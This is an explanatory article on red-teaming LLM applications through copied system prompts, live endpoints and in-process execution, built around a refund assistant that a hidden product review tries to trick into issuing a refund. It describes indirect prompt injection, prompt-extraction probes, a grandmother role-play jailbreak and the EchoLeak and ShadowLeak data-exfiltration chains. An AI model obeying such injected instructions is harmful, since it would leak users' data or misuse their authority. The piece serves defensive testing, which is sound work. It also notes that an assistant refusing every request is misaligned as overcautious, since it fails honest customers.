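# Red-teaming LLM applications at three levels: system prompt, live endpoint and in-process execution

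## How an LLM application is built and where a test can enter it

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's agreement, to find weaknesses before a hostile party does. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. The practice reached computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency set up teams to assess the security of classified systems. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it spread to large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text by continuing the text they receive, and to the products that companies build on them.

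An LLM application contains much more than the model, and a tester can attack it at three points. The first is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the application places before the user's messages in each model call. The second is the endpoint, the network address where the running application accepts requests and returns answers. The third is the application's own code, which the tester can load and execute inside the test. The choice of point determines which components run during the test and how much of the run the tester can record.

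### The path of one request

Suppose a web shop runs a refund assistant that can look up orders, read product reviews and issue refunds. The shop refunds purchases up to 30 days after delivery. A customer whose kettle arrived 60 days ago writes that it leaks and asks whether other buyers have had the same trouble. Her request follows the production code path, the sequence of program steps that a real user's request passes through. The shop's sequence is typical, though the order varies between applications and some lack a step or two.

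The gateway comes first. It checks the customer's login, attaches her identity to the request, and rejects callers who have no valid login or who exceed a rate limit (a cap on requests in a given time). Rate limits help control costs as well as protect uptime. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes "denial-of-wallet" attacks, in which someone floods an application with requests to run up its operator's bill.

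An input filter then inspects the message. It may strip invisible characters and reject text that resembles a known attack. An attacker can get past such filters by changing the script, the word boundaries or the language while keeping the meaning. The shop's filter also has a simpler weakness because it checks only the customer's message.

Next, the session store adds the earlier turns of the conversation, and retrieval adds passages from a document search, here the shop's returns policy. Prompt assembly joins these with the system prompt and the descriptions of the available tools, and drops older turns if the result is too long. The resulting prompt can differ from one request to the next. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications*, a guide to a widely used open-source testing tool, describes a trip planner whose code switches to a different prompt when the destination is Australia.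 A tester who copies only one of those prompts into a file leaves the other untested.

The model call turns the assembled input into either a reply or a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. The functions are in the application's code, and the agent harness runs them. The harness is the code around a model that assembles its context, runs its tool calls and repeats until the task ends. In the shop, one model call produces a request for the customer's order. The harness runs it and appends the result, and the next model call produces a request for reviews of the kettle. Each pass through this loop adds text that neither the customer nor the developer wrote.

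Before running a tool, the harness can check whether the customer is allowed to have what the call requests. Some applications omit this check. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes a deliberately weak chatbot with three tools, for weather, internal documents and email. Administrators were allowed to use all three, and ordinary users only the weather tool. But the chatbot only put a note about the user's role before each message and relied on the model to enforce the restriction, so anyone who could persuade the model to ignore it could use the administrator's tools. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend letting the model propose an action but using ordinary code to decide whether it runs.

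An output filter at the end of the path removes or blocks forbidden content, such as another customer's address. The application then sends the reply to the customer's browser and saves it in the session store, so it becomes part of the input to her next request.

### The hidden review

Suppose someone posts a review of the kettle that includes an instruction for the assistant to refund the order under discussion. This is a prompt injection, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define as causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. They distinguish it from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. An injection is direct when the user sends the hostile instructions, and indirect when the instructions are hidden in content the application reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result.

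A probe is one adversarial test case, consisting of an attack input and the violation it is meant to cause. Here the input is the review, and the violation is a refund on a 60-day-old order.

The indirect kind is awkward to test because of how the hostile text gets in. The customer's message is innocent, her login is valid, and the input filter has nothing to catch. The hostile text arrives later, in the result of the review tool, and only because the application's own code fetched it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this pattern a confused deputy, in which a user delegates authority to an agent, and the agent reads an attacker's text and uses that authority for the attacker's purpose. A faithful test therefore needs the fetching code, or at least a good imitation of it.

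The model may ignore the probe's instruction, or it may produce a refund call. The harness may reject that call after checking the delivery date against the 30-day limit, or the call may go through. A test of the model alone would count the rejected call as a successful attack, although the shop has lost nothing. Such a test can also miss a vulnerability, because a model that resists an instruction in the user's message may follow the same instruction in a tool result.

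The argument that security belongs to the whole system and not to the model predates most of today's agents. By January 2025, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products and described its work as emulating real attacks on end-to-end systems, which goes beyond what model safety benchmarks cover. In July 2025, Majumdar and colleagues criticized the field for still concentrating on flaws in individual models and neglecting how models behave inside applications. They proposed red-teaming at two levels, a "micro" level for the model and a "macro" level for the system across seven stages, from inception to retirement.

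Their paper argues from the history of security work and contains no measurements, so it does not show how often a model-only test misleads. They also concede that cybersecurity methods may not carry over to systems whose behaviour is probabilistic. A model-only test can mislead because, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out, a string that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that is allowed to write to a database.

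The macro level also covers much more than a test runner can test. At the inception stage, a red team would ask whether an assistant should issue refunds at all. System-prompt, endpoint and in-process tests all start after someone has decided that it should.

### The parts of a red-team run

An automated run has four parts: an attack generator, a target adapter, the application and a scorer. A program called the test runner sends the probes, collects the results and passes them to the scorer.

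The attack generator writes the attack inputs, usually with its own language model. Promptfoo's *Architecture* splits this work between plugins, which produce hostile input for one type of vulnerability, and strategies, which deliver that input in a form such as an encoding or a multi-turn conversation. If an attempt fails, the generator can use the reply to write a follow-up, and repeat this until an attack succeeds or the run reaches its attempt limit.

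The target adapter turns a probe into a call that the application accepts and reads the reply. In Palo Alto Networks' *Custom Target Adapters*, the adapter for an ordinary web service is a pair of functions, one that prepares the request and one that processes the response. For less standard connections, the tester writes the whole call. Optional functions handle login and the session. An adapter has to do more for the hidden review than for a direct injection, because the run has to deliver text in two places. The innocent question goes in as the customer's message, and the hostile review must already be where the review tool will look, which may be the real review database or a stub, a controlled stand-in for it.

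The scorer decides whether the violation occurred. It can be a judge, a language model that reads the reply or the record of the run, or an oracle, a program that checks records or the application's state. Both can use only what the adapter returns. Promptfoo's adapter for web endpoints expects the answer inside the HTTP response, and the tester can configure it to extract a single field. For the shop, that field would contain the text of the assistant's reply but no information about the payment system. Judges also make mistakes on the text they do receive. In NVISO's first run, the judge scored the chatbot as withstanding 93.33% of the test cases, but a manual check found one successful attack it had missed, which lowered the figure to 86.66%. One miss changed the result this much because the run was very small (the percentages are consistent with 15 cases).

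### Where the adapter connects

The three levels differ in what the adapter connects to. In a system-prompt test, the adapter sends a copy of the system prompt and the attack input to the model provider's interface, and none of the application's code runs. In an endpoint test, the adapter sends a network request to the running application, much as the shop's web page does. In an in-process test, the runner loads the application's code into a process it controls, and the adapter calls a function in that code.

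| Step in the path | System prompt alone | Live endpoint | In-process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Absent | Runs | Usually absent |
| Input filter | Absent | Runs | Runs if it is part of the application's code |
| Session store | Tester writes any history by hand | Runs | Runs, or a stub replaces it |
| Retrieval | Tester pastes in any documents | Runs | Runs, or a stub replaces it |
| Prompt assembly | Fixed copy of the prompt | Runs | Runs |
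| Model call | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Tool loop and permission checks | Absent | Run | Run, often with stubs behind the tools |
| Output filter | Absent | Runs | Runs if it is part of the application's code |
| Display and storage | Absent | Storage runs; display needs a browser | Storage may run; display is absent |

Some tests are hard to assign to a level. A developer who runs the shop's application on a laptop and sends it network requests at a local address is doing an endpoint test, but on a private copy with no gateway in front of it. A custom Python script in a testing tool may import the application's code or only pass a request on to a server, so you can't tell the level just from seeing the script listed in a configuration file. Other tests bypass the model. *AI security testing*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises testers to send crafted tool calls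 directly to the code that validates them. At the shop, a tester would call the refund check with the 60-day-old order and see whether it refuses. Such a test gives the same result every time, which is not guaranteed for tests that go through the model.

The list of "common target types" in Promptfoo's *Getting started* guide is the closest match to this three-way division in a tool's documentation. It has one heading for attacks on an API endpoint, one for specific prompts and models (for users who have no live endpoint), and one for "talking directly to your app". The match is loose because the last heading covers HTTP requests as well as custom code, and the guide presents the three as configuration alternatives without a description of what each leaves out. Promptfoo's architecture page instead lists four target types, including a browser.

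Other publishers divide the subject differently. Palo Alto Networks' *Targets* sorts targets into models, applications and agents. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the work into model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and runtime behaviour analysis. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and grouped the testing tools into ready-made benchmarks and customisable harnesses. None of these documents uses system prompt, endpoint and in-process execution as three levels, though another tool's manual may.

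### Realism and visibility

The three levels differ in both realism and visibility, so ranking them by realism alone is incomplete. Realism is how much of the deployment runs during the test. Visibility is how much of the run the tester has on record, ideally as a step-by-step trace of the model calls, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results.

The hidden review shows that a test that runs more of the application may let the tester see less of it. At the shop's endpoint nearly everything runs, but the tester may get back only a sentence or two. The tester may read that a refund was made when the harness blocked it, or read about leaking kettles while the payment system sends the money. An in-process run can capture the review as it entered the prompt, the refund call with its arguments and the result of the permission check, but it will miss a fault in the gateway, which doesn't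 run. A system-prompt test gives a complete record, but only of the very small part of the application that it runs.

Tests at the same level can also differ in realism. Pillar Security, a vendor in this market, asks separately whether test inputs take the same path as production inputs, including any summarising or rewording on the way, and whether the evaluation covers what happens when the application renders the model's response. An endpoint test can fall short on both. Promptfoo's *Connecting to Targets* suggests that testers who run into rate limits add a special header to their requests and have the target exempt requests that carry it. For applications that stream their replies piece by piece, it suggests offering an alternative endpoint that returns each reply whole. Both workarounds are sensible, but they move the test off the path that a customer's request takes. Ordinary software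 testing met a related difficulty when single programs were split into networked services. *Testing Strategies in a Microservice Architecture* observes that strategies suited to in-process applications then needed rethinking.

Testers can be given a better view of what the application does without changing how realistic the test is. If the shop's engineers give them access to server logs, the endpoint test runs the same code as before, but the testers can now find out whether the refund call went through. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang ask operators to log the identifiers of retrieved documents, tool arguments, policy decisions, user approvals and the model version, as well as prompts and replies. These records are also useful after release. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) argues that red-teaming always lags behind attacks that emerge only in continuous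 operation, and that operators therefore need records that link behaviour across the stages of a request. A shop that already keeps such records for its incident team needs to add little to make its endpoint test results interpretable.

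## Testing the system prompt by itself

To test a system prompt by itself, a tester needs only a copy of it and an account with a model provider. The shop's system prompt contains the refund assistant's instructions, including the 30-day rule.

### From prompt file to score

The tester first copies the prompt out of the application's code or configuration and fills in plausible values for details the code would add at run time, such as the date or the customer's name. The model version, reasoning mode and temperature (which controls how random the choice of each word is) should match production. The runner then puts the attack input where the customer's message would go, calls the provider's programming interface (API), and passes the reply to a judge or a simple text-matching program.

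Because replies vary, the runner sends each input several times and reports the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that cause the defined violation. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn that an ASR describes one session and may not be reproducible, and they suggest using several successive runs to get a rough estimate. They also want probes that suit the application's business, such as attacks about banking for a banking chatbot. By the same reasoning, the shop would learn little about attacks involving refunds from a low ASR on a stock collection of jailbreaks.

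No money can move in such a test, so the tester has to define the violation as something that appears in text. For the shop, that could be any reply that promises a refund on the 60-day-old kettle.

### Pasting in the hidden review

A direct injection is easy to reproduce because the attack is the customer's message. The hidden review is harder to reproduce because no code runs to fetch it. The simplest solution is to paste the review into the customer's message, below her question, under a heading that labels it as a product review. The tester can then see whether the model follows the hostile instruction despite the 30-day rule.

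But the instruction here seems to come from the customer, while in production it would be in a tool result. Developers train models to give different priority to instructions from different sources, so the test's outcome may not carry over to production. Many APIs accept a handwritten conversation history, so the tester can imitate production more closely by writing a fake review lookup and putting the hostile review in its result. The tester can also describe the shop's tools in the request, so that the model can produce a structured refund call. The runner records the call without executing it.

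In production the order lookup supplies the delivery date, but here the tester has to write it in, which is easy to forget. Without the date, the model can't know that the kettle is outside the 30-day limit, so a promised refund doesn't show whether the attack worked.

Even a careful imitation can't show whether the review tool would have returned that review.

### garak

garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner from NVIDIA, automates these steps with a large stock of known attacks. It has been around long enough to have its own paper, *garak: A Framework for Security Probing Large Language Models*, which the course module *Automated AI Red Teaming at Scale* credits with introducing it.

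In garak, a generator is the connection to the model. A probe produces attack inputs aimed at one kind of failure, so it usually contains many test cases, and a detector checks the replies for that failure. Optional "buffs" alter the inputs before they reach the model, for example by encoding them. By default, garak runs each selected probe and applies that probe's recommended detectors to the output. For example, one probe uses a role-play about a grandmother to ask for a Windows 10 product key, and its main detector looks for product keys in the reply.

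garak sends each prompt five times unless the tester changes the setting. The detector gives every reply a score between 0 and 1, and the default cut-off for a successful attack is 0.5. The course module describes this cut-off as the share of attempts that must succeed before a probe fails. The tool's documentation defines it for a single result, so a tester who lowers it to 0.1 makes each reply more likely to count as a hit and does not set a 10% limit on the ASR. The tool can also calculate a 95% confidence interval for the ASR, but only from 30 results upwards. Five replies to one attack are too few.

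The first setting for an application developer to check is the system prompt. The default is a placeholder, "You are an AI model and this is a system prompt", so a scan with the default settings doesn't test the shop's instructions. Replacing the placeholder is not always enough, because individual probes can override the system prompt. For example, garak's probe for system prompt extraction, which tries to make a model reveal its instructions, by default uses a sample of 50 system prompts from public datasets. A good result then shows that the model tends not to reveal system prompts, but the test doesn't cover the shop's own prompt unless the tester changes the probe's list of sources to include it.

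garak's newer *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* feature is based on the observation that "a target is rarely just a model". It separates the technique of an attack from the behaviour the attack is meant to elicit, and it also checks how the model behaves without an attack. At the shop, the tester would first ask politely for a refund on the 60-day-old kettle. If the model agrees, a refund granted later, with the hidden review present, is not evidence that the injection worked. As of July 2026, the documentation called the feature experimental and incomplete, but a tester can send the polite request with any tool.

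### Tools made for system prompts

Some smaller tools are designed to test one developer's system prompt. Prompt Security's *Prompt Fuzzer* runs attacks against a prompt and returns a security score, and promptmap does much the same but has no vendor behind it. It is unclear whether either is still maintained. In spring 2025, RepositoryStats' *prompt-security / ps-fuzz* listed August 2024 as the date of Prompt Fuzzer's latest release. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison that takes its dates from GitHub, gives December 1, 2025 as the date of promptmap's last commit and lists no published releases. By contrast, garak had a release in October 2026.

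promptmap is still worth knowing for its simple design. *promptmap2* (Sen, 2025), a conference abstract by the tool's creator, describes a program that runs an application's system prompt, sends it attack prompts and checks the responses. According to SourceForge, one model acts as the application and another decides whether the attack succeeded. The supplied rules cover prompt theft, jailbreaks, harmful content, social bias and "distraction", which means getting the assistant to do work unrelated to its purpose. *Testing Prompt Injection Attacks with promptmap2*, which Sen wrote as utkusen, explains that the tool repeats each attack five times by default because an application may look secure in the first few attempts. The tool can save its results in a file that automated build checks can read.

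promptmap can also attack an application over HTTP, so its name in a report doesn't settle which level the tester used.

### How much the wording matters

Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, measured the effect of wording on a task close to the refund decision, in which an email assistant decides, with no human involved, whether to follow the links in a message. He wrote 10 system prompts and tested each on 11 models with the same 2,000 synthetic emails, half phishing and half legitimate, for a total of 220,000 decisions. He put each email in the user's message, so the experiment was a prompt-only test. The model answered with a 1 or a 0, which left almost no doubt about the scoring.

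GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of the phishing emails when the prompt described a security-first assistant, and 97% when it described an efficient one. These figures come from one model and from ordinary phishing emails with no instructions aimed at the model, so they do not apply to prompt injection. Still, a few sentences about an assistant's priorities can determine whether an attack succeeds.

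A useless assistant can also have a low attack success rate. A refund prompt that made the model refuse everyone would have an ASR of zero. Litvak therefore counted the legitimate emails that each combination of model and prompt blocked. After a penalty for those errors, only 4 of the 110 combinations still looked fit to deploy. The shop needs honest refund requests in its test set for the same reason.

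His best prompts told the model to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. One of them caught 93.7% of the phishing while blocking 3.8% of the legitimate mail. Then he isolated 73 phishing emails in which the attacker had registered one domain and used it for both the sender and the link. On these emails, prompts of this type lost up to half of their detection rate, because the models followed their instructions and the attacker had made the domains match. Anyone who edits a prompt until it passes a fixed set of probes runs the same risk, so it makes sense to hold back some probes, including a few designed to satisfy the new wording.

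Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested jailbreaks directly. They combined 520 harmful requests with six jailbreak techniques and compared a prompt that gives the model a role ("a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant") with one that sets safe answering as its task. Converted from their safety rates, the attack success rates for three of the models were:

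| Model | No defensive prompt | Role wording | Task wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.4% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 21.0% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.5% | 4.5% | 7.3% |

Both wordings helped a good deal, but which one worked better depended on the model. The models are small and some are several years old, and a judge model scored the replies, so the percentages are a poor guide to a current commercial model. The change in ranking between models is a good reason to test a prompt on the model that will run it.

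Both experiments change only the wording. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison, running one model with and without a safety prompt, and adds a test of statistical significance. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) extends the approach to 100 system prompts on a single small model and sends 2,622 attacks to each, for a total of 262,200 combinations. It treats every prompt as a separate target, even those that set only a tone of voice or an output format. For the shop, an edit to the assistant's manner therefore deserves a rerun as much as an edit to its refund rule.

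### How the copy drifts from production

Results from testing the system prompt by itself apply to the deployed assistant only to the extent that the copied request resembles the real one. At the shop, six differences between the two requests could mislead the tester.

| Difference | False alarm or miss |
|---|---|
| The copy has blanks or invented values where production code fills in a template | Miss: hostile text in a customer's display name never reaches the model. False alarm: without today's date, the model cannot apply the 30-day rule and promises a refund. |
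| The request has no tool definitions | Miss: the model cannot produce a refund call, so the reply looks like harmless chat. False alarm: the model claims to have made a refund that it had no means to make. |
| There is no conversation history | Miss: an attack that wins small concessions over several turns fails as a single message. |
| The sampling settings differ | Miss: at temperature zero the model gives nearly the same safe reply each time, while production settings let through one attack in twenty. |
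| The tester uses another model version | False alarm: an older model follows an injection that the deployed one ignores. Miss: a newer model resists an attack that still works in production. |
| There are no filters | False alarm: the attack succeeds in the test, but the shop's input filter would have rejected it. |

Most of these errors follow from how applications work, but it takes experiments to show how often they happen. Data from Wang and colleagues give some idea for history and settings. When they added three harmless question-and-answer pairs to the task wording, the ASR rose from 3.5% to 24.7% on Qwen-7B-Chat but fell from 6.9% to 2.2% on Qwen3-8B. Because the effect can go in either direction, a tester can't correct for missing history by adding a few points to the result. Wang and colleagues conclude that such examples generally strengthen role wordings and weaken task wordings,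 but this conclusion is shaky because their averages across four datasets show a slight loss of safety for both.

Reasoning mode also made a large difference. With no defensive prompt, the ASR on Qwen3-8B was 24.4% in its ordinary mode and 48.0% in its "think" mode. A team that turns reasoning off during tests to save money, but deploys the assistant with it on, could badly underestimate the ASR.

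The shop can avoid several of these errors by recording a complete request that the application sends to the model provider, then replaying it with the attack added. The recording preserves the filled-in template, tool definitions, history and settings. However, it goes out of date when the application changes, and replaying it doesn't run the application's filters. The tester could instead import the shop's prompt-building code and generate a fresh request for every run. This executes part of the application, so it is partway to an in-process test.

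### What this level is good for

*Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) describes a hypothetical team whose new internal chatbot is working well when the security department asks whether anyone has tried to jailbreak it. The team wants to know, "How do I test this model right now, with hardware I already own?" Prompt-only testing is a good way to do this because each attempt takes one model call, plus another if a judge reads the reply. Testers don't have to arrange a login, prepare a test account or worry about issuing a real refund.

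The low cost makes it practical to run the same probes after every edit. According to the course module, this is worth doing because a revised system prompt or a new base model can silently bring back a weakness that the team had already fixed. Suppose the shop adds a sentence telling the assistant to be generous with unhappy customers, and successful attacks rise from 4 in 100 to 19 in 100. If the model, settings and probes are unchanged, the new sentence is the most likely cause, and the developer can remove it and run the test again. A similar rise at the live endpoint might come from a changed filter or a different set of retrieved reviews. The shop can also use this method to compare two models before choosing one.

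Prompt extraction is also well suited to testing at this level, as long as the test uses the shop's real prompt. The violation is complete once the prompt's words appear in the reply, so a program can detect a verbatim leak by comparing the two texts. Detecting a paraphrased or translated leak requires a judge. In production, an output filter might still stop a leak that appears in this test.

The limit is more serious for refunds, because a prompt-only test can measure how often the model asks for a forbidden refund but not whether the refund would go through. Better wording also has a limit. On 10 especially difficult single-domain phishing emails, even the best combination Litvak found let most of the attacks through, because the attacker could often satisfy the checks that the prompt described. He concludes that the assistant probably needs facts from outside the email, such as the age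 of a domain. The shop's harness already checks an equivalent fact, the delivery date, but a prompt-only test never runs that check.

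## Testing the running service through its endpoint

The delivery-date check finally runs when the tester sends messages to the shop's endpoint, as does everything else that handles a customer's message. The tester needs only an address, an account and the format of a request, not the shop's code or a copy of its system prompt.

The tester needs permission, because an endpoint test is an attack on a working system and may well be illegal without the owner's consent. The shop should give this consent in writing, listing the addresses, accounts, dates and kinds of attack it covers and naming a person who can stop the run. The shop can't consent for other companies, so the tester should also check the terms of the hosting company, the model provider and the payment service that the probes will reach.

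### From login to answer

The shop creates a test customer who bought a kettle and received it 60 days ago. The test runner logs in as this customer and receives a token, a string that proves her identity in later requests. The runner sends each probe as an HTTP request, the kind of message a browser sends to a website. The request has an address, headers (labelled fields, one of which holds the token) and a body containing the customer's message. The response also has headers and a body, plus a status code such as 200 for success or 429 for too many requests.

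The target adapter needs all these details. The configuration below adapts examples from Promptfoo's *HTTP/HTTPS API* to the shop, with invented field names:

```yaml
providers:
  - id: https
    config:
      # Address of the shop's chat service
      url: '{{env.SHOP_CHAT_URL}}'
      method: 'POST'
      headers:
        'Content-Type': 'application/json'
        # Login of the test customer
        'Authorization': 'Bearer {{env.TEST_CUSTOMER_TOKEN}}'
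      body:
        # The attack input goes here
        message: '{{prompt}}'
        # Connects the turns of one conversation
        sessionId: '{{sessionId}}'
      # The part of the response that goes to the scorer
      transformResponse: 'json.reply'
      # Treat every code outside 200-299 as an error
      validateStatus: 'status >= 200 && status <= 299'
defaultTest:
  options:
    # A new session for each test case
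    transformVars: '{ ...vars, sessionId: context.uuid }'
```

Promptfoo replaces the names in double braces with values before it sends the request. It takes the address and token from the tester's environment, which keeps them out of the file.

Attacks that take several turns need a session ID to link the requests. Here the runner generates an ID for each test case, and the shop's service accepts it. Other services issue the ID themselves, so the tester writes an expression that reads it from the response, and the next request includes it. If the adapter does neither, the service may treat every turn as a new conversation, and an attack that builds on small concessions in earlier turns then fails because of the test setup.

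Many chat services stream their replies in pieces. With ordinary HTTP, the tester can join them with code in `transformResponse`. Other services use a WebSocket, which is a connection that stays open so both sides can send messages at any time. The adapter then has to recognise when a reply ends. Promptfoo's *WebSockets* describes a function that receives each incoming message, adds its text to the answer so far and reports whether the answer is complete. Some services also send a "typing" notice first, and garak by default waits for the typing to finish before taking the reply.

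Promptfoo opens a new WebSocket connection for every call. A service that identifies a conversation by its connection would therefore treat each turn as a new conversation, even if the tester had set everything else up correctly.

### Planting the hidden review

In a prompt-only test, the tester could write the hostile review into a fake tool result. At the endpoint, the tester has to post it through the shop's review form, from a second test account, and wait until it appears in the review search. This is more work, but it also tests whether the shop's moderation would stop the review.

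If the attack fails, the tester can't tell from the reply whether the model resisted the instruction in the review or never received it. To find out, the tester can add a harmless invented detail to the review, such as the kettle's handle turning purple, and have the test customer first ask whether other buyers mention the handle. If the assistant answers that one buyer's handle turned purple, the review reached the model, at least for that question.

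If this probe runs on the public site, real customers who ask about the same kettle could bring the hostile review into their own conversations. That alone is a good reason to run it on a separate copy of the service, or on a product that customers can't find.

### PyRIT's HTTP and browser targets

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source Python library for red-teaming, has an HTTP target that uses a captured request as a template. According to Microsoft's *HTTP Target*, the tester uses the application in a browser, copies the request with the browser's developer tools or an intercepting proxy, and replaces the message with a placeholder. The tester also supplies a function that extracts the answer from the response. This works for products without a public API, such as Bing Image Creator, where the captured cookies authenticate the request. In NCC Group's *Proxying PyRIT for fun and profit*, a security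 tester prefers this target for applications because he can build any HTTP request with it.

Quotation marks or line breaks in an attack can make the body of a captured request invalid, so Microsoft's example passes the text through a converter that escapes them. A missing placeholder is harder to notice. In Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.prompt_target.http_target.http_target*, as of March 2026, PyRIT raises no error when the placeholder is missing and sends the captured request unchanged. The application then receives the same harmless message every time and appears to resist every attack.

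The same code converts the request's path to lower case after it inserts the attack. If the placeholder is in the path, as in the Bing example, the attack loses its capital letters. This leaves ordinary prose readable but corrupts Base64 text, in which upper-case and lower-case letters have different meanings. The tester can see both faults by checking what the application received, in a proxy or in the server's log.

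PyRIT can also operate the web page itself through Playwright, a browser automation library. The script in Microsoft's *Generic Playwright Target* types the attack into the input box, clicks the send button, waits for a new message from the assistant and returns its text. The script waits only for the message to appear, so it could return just the first few words if the page streams its replies. A tester who adapts it to such a page needs to make it wait for a sign that the reply is complete, such as the send button becoming available again.

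Microsoft has also written targets for its own Copilot assistants. The one in *Playwright Copilot Target* can attach to a browser where the tester has already logged in. *WebSocket Copilot Target* describes an alternative that relies less on browser automation because it exchanges messages with Microsoft 365 Copilot directly. By default, it still logs in through an automated browser, which may not work if the company requires multi-factor authentication. In that case, the tester can copy an access token from a browser by hand.

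Copilot keeps the conversation on its own servers, and the WebSocket target can neither set the system prompt nor change earlier messages. This rules out attacks that rewrite the conversation. An outside attacker usually has the same restriction. An attack on the shop's prompt that succeeded only because the tester made up an earlier answer from the assistant may be impossible at the shop's endpoint.

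### A model API is not the product

A test can use HTTP and still bypass the application. The first example on Microsoft's HTTP target page sends its request to a model deployment on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The request contains the message, a temperature and a limit of 50 tokens (pieces of words) on the reply, but no system prompt, and no application code handles it. Several replies in the sample runs stop mid-sentence, presumably because of the limit, and these cut-offs aren't evidence of how a finished product would behave.

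Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how much a product can add to its model. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Copilot ran on GPT-4. Microsoft had added a search over the user's emails and files, a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove external links, and browser rules that restricted where the page could load images from. A test of GPT-4 through its API would have run none of these.

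### EchoLeak

All of those parts played a role in EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability that Ravia's team at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) date the discovery to January 2025, Microsoft's fix to May and the public disclosure to June 11.

The attack began with an email to an employee of the target company. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could add the email to the model's input along with internal documents. The email's instructions were worded as if for the employee, and the classifier missed them. The instructions led the model to include an image in its answer, with confidential data in the image's address. The link filter didn't recognise the format of the address and let it through.

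The data left the company when the chat page displayed the answer, because the browser automatically tried to load the image. The browser rules allowed images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request. That service passed the data to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything.

Microsoft gave the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

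The display of model output had been a weak point before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw in which the stolen data was in a link, so the attack worked only if the user clicked it. When researchers found a way to leak data from Amazon Q for Business, Amazon fixed this by no longer displaying links, which required no change to the model.

An ordinary HTTP test would be poorly suited to EchoLeak because the adapter would receive the answer as text, including the image's address, but wouldn't load the image. A careful judge might notice the confidential data in the address, but the test couldn't show whether the browser rules would have stopped the leak.

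A browser test would load the image and cause the leak. But PyRIT's generic script returns only the text of the message, which doesn't include an image's address. After a successful attack, the scorer could therefore receive only a harmless sentence. To detect the leak, the tester has to record the browser's network requests or control the server at that address.

The choice of what to record matters even more with later flaws such as SearchLeak, another chain of weaknesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the security company Varonis disclosed in 2026. The Next Web reports that the attack needed one click on a genuine Microsoft link. According to an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an image in the answer loaded before the output filter acted. A test that reads only the finished answer could therefore see the cleaned version and miss the leak. PyRIT's WebSocket target for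 Copilot, for example, ignores partial messages and keeps only the final text.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, an attack in which an email with hidden instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search the user's inbox for sensitive data and send it to an outside address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so even a full record of the browser's traffic might not show it. A tester could still detect such a leak by putting invented data in the inbox and watching for it at the receiving server.

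### The model behind the name

An endpoint test also uses the model the service is actually running, which may differ from the one named in the configuration. For example, the provider may serve a quantized version, which stores the model's weights at lower precision to save memory and money. Attack results for the original model may not apply to the quantized version.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a statistical test to compare an API with a trusted copy of the model. The tester sends the same prompts to both, then tests whether the two sets of replies could come from the same distribution. To evaluate candidate tests, the researchers collected 1 million replies from five models, including quantized and watermarked versions and copies served through other APIs.

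*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) uses this method on "shadow APIs", unofficial services advertised as providing well-known models. It covers three providers and eight model configurations, using questions from four benchmarks. At one provider, the services sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave replies that differed significantly from the official models' on two benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in science.

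The significance threshold was 5%, so a provider that serves the right model would still fail about one test in twenty by chance. Passing doesn't prove that a provider is honest, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. A significant difference also doesn't identify which model the provider used instead.

The system prompt and tools change the assistant's replies, so the shop can't compare them with a bare model's in this way, but it can compare them with the assistant's earlier replies. The tester can send the same harmless questions every month. If the replies shift noticeably when the shop hasn't released a change, the provider may have changed the model, and the old attacks need to be rerun.

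### When a broken test looks like a secure service

When a request fails to reach the assistant, no refund is issued, so the runner may count the attack as resisted. Counting technical faults this way lowers the reported attack success rate. For example, suppose the login expires after the first 120 of 200 attempts, and the other 80 return only the login page. If 12 of the first 120 succeeded, the runner reports 12 out of 200, or 6%, but the rate among attempts that reached the assistant was 12 out of 120, or 10%.

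Default settings make this mistake easy. Promptfoo accepts every status code unless the tester sets a rule, as in the configuration above, so an "access denied" page can go to the scorer as the assistant's answer. PyRIT's HTTP target doesn't check the status code and follows redirects, so an expired login can return a login page with status code 200, which even a status rule would accept. The adapter should also check that the response contains the field meant to hold the assistant's answer.

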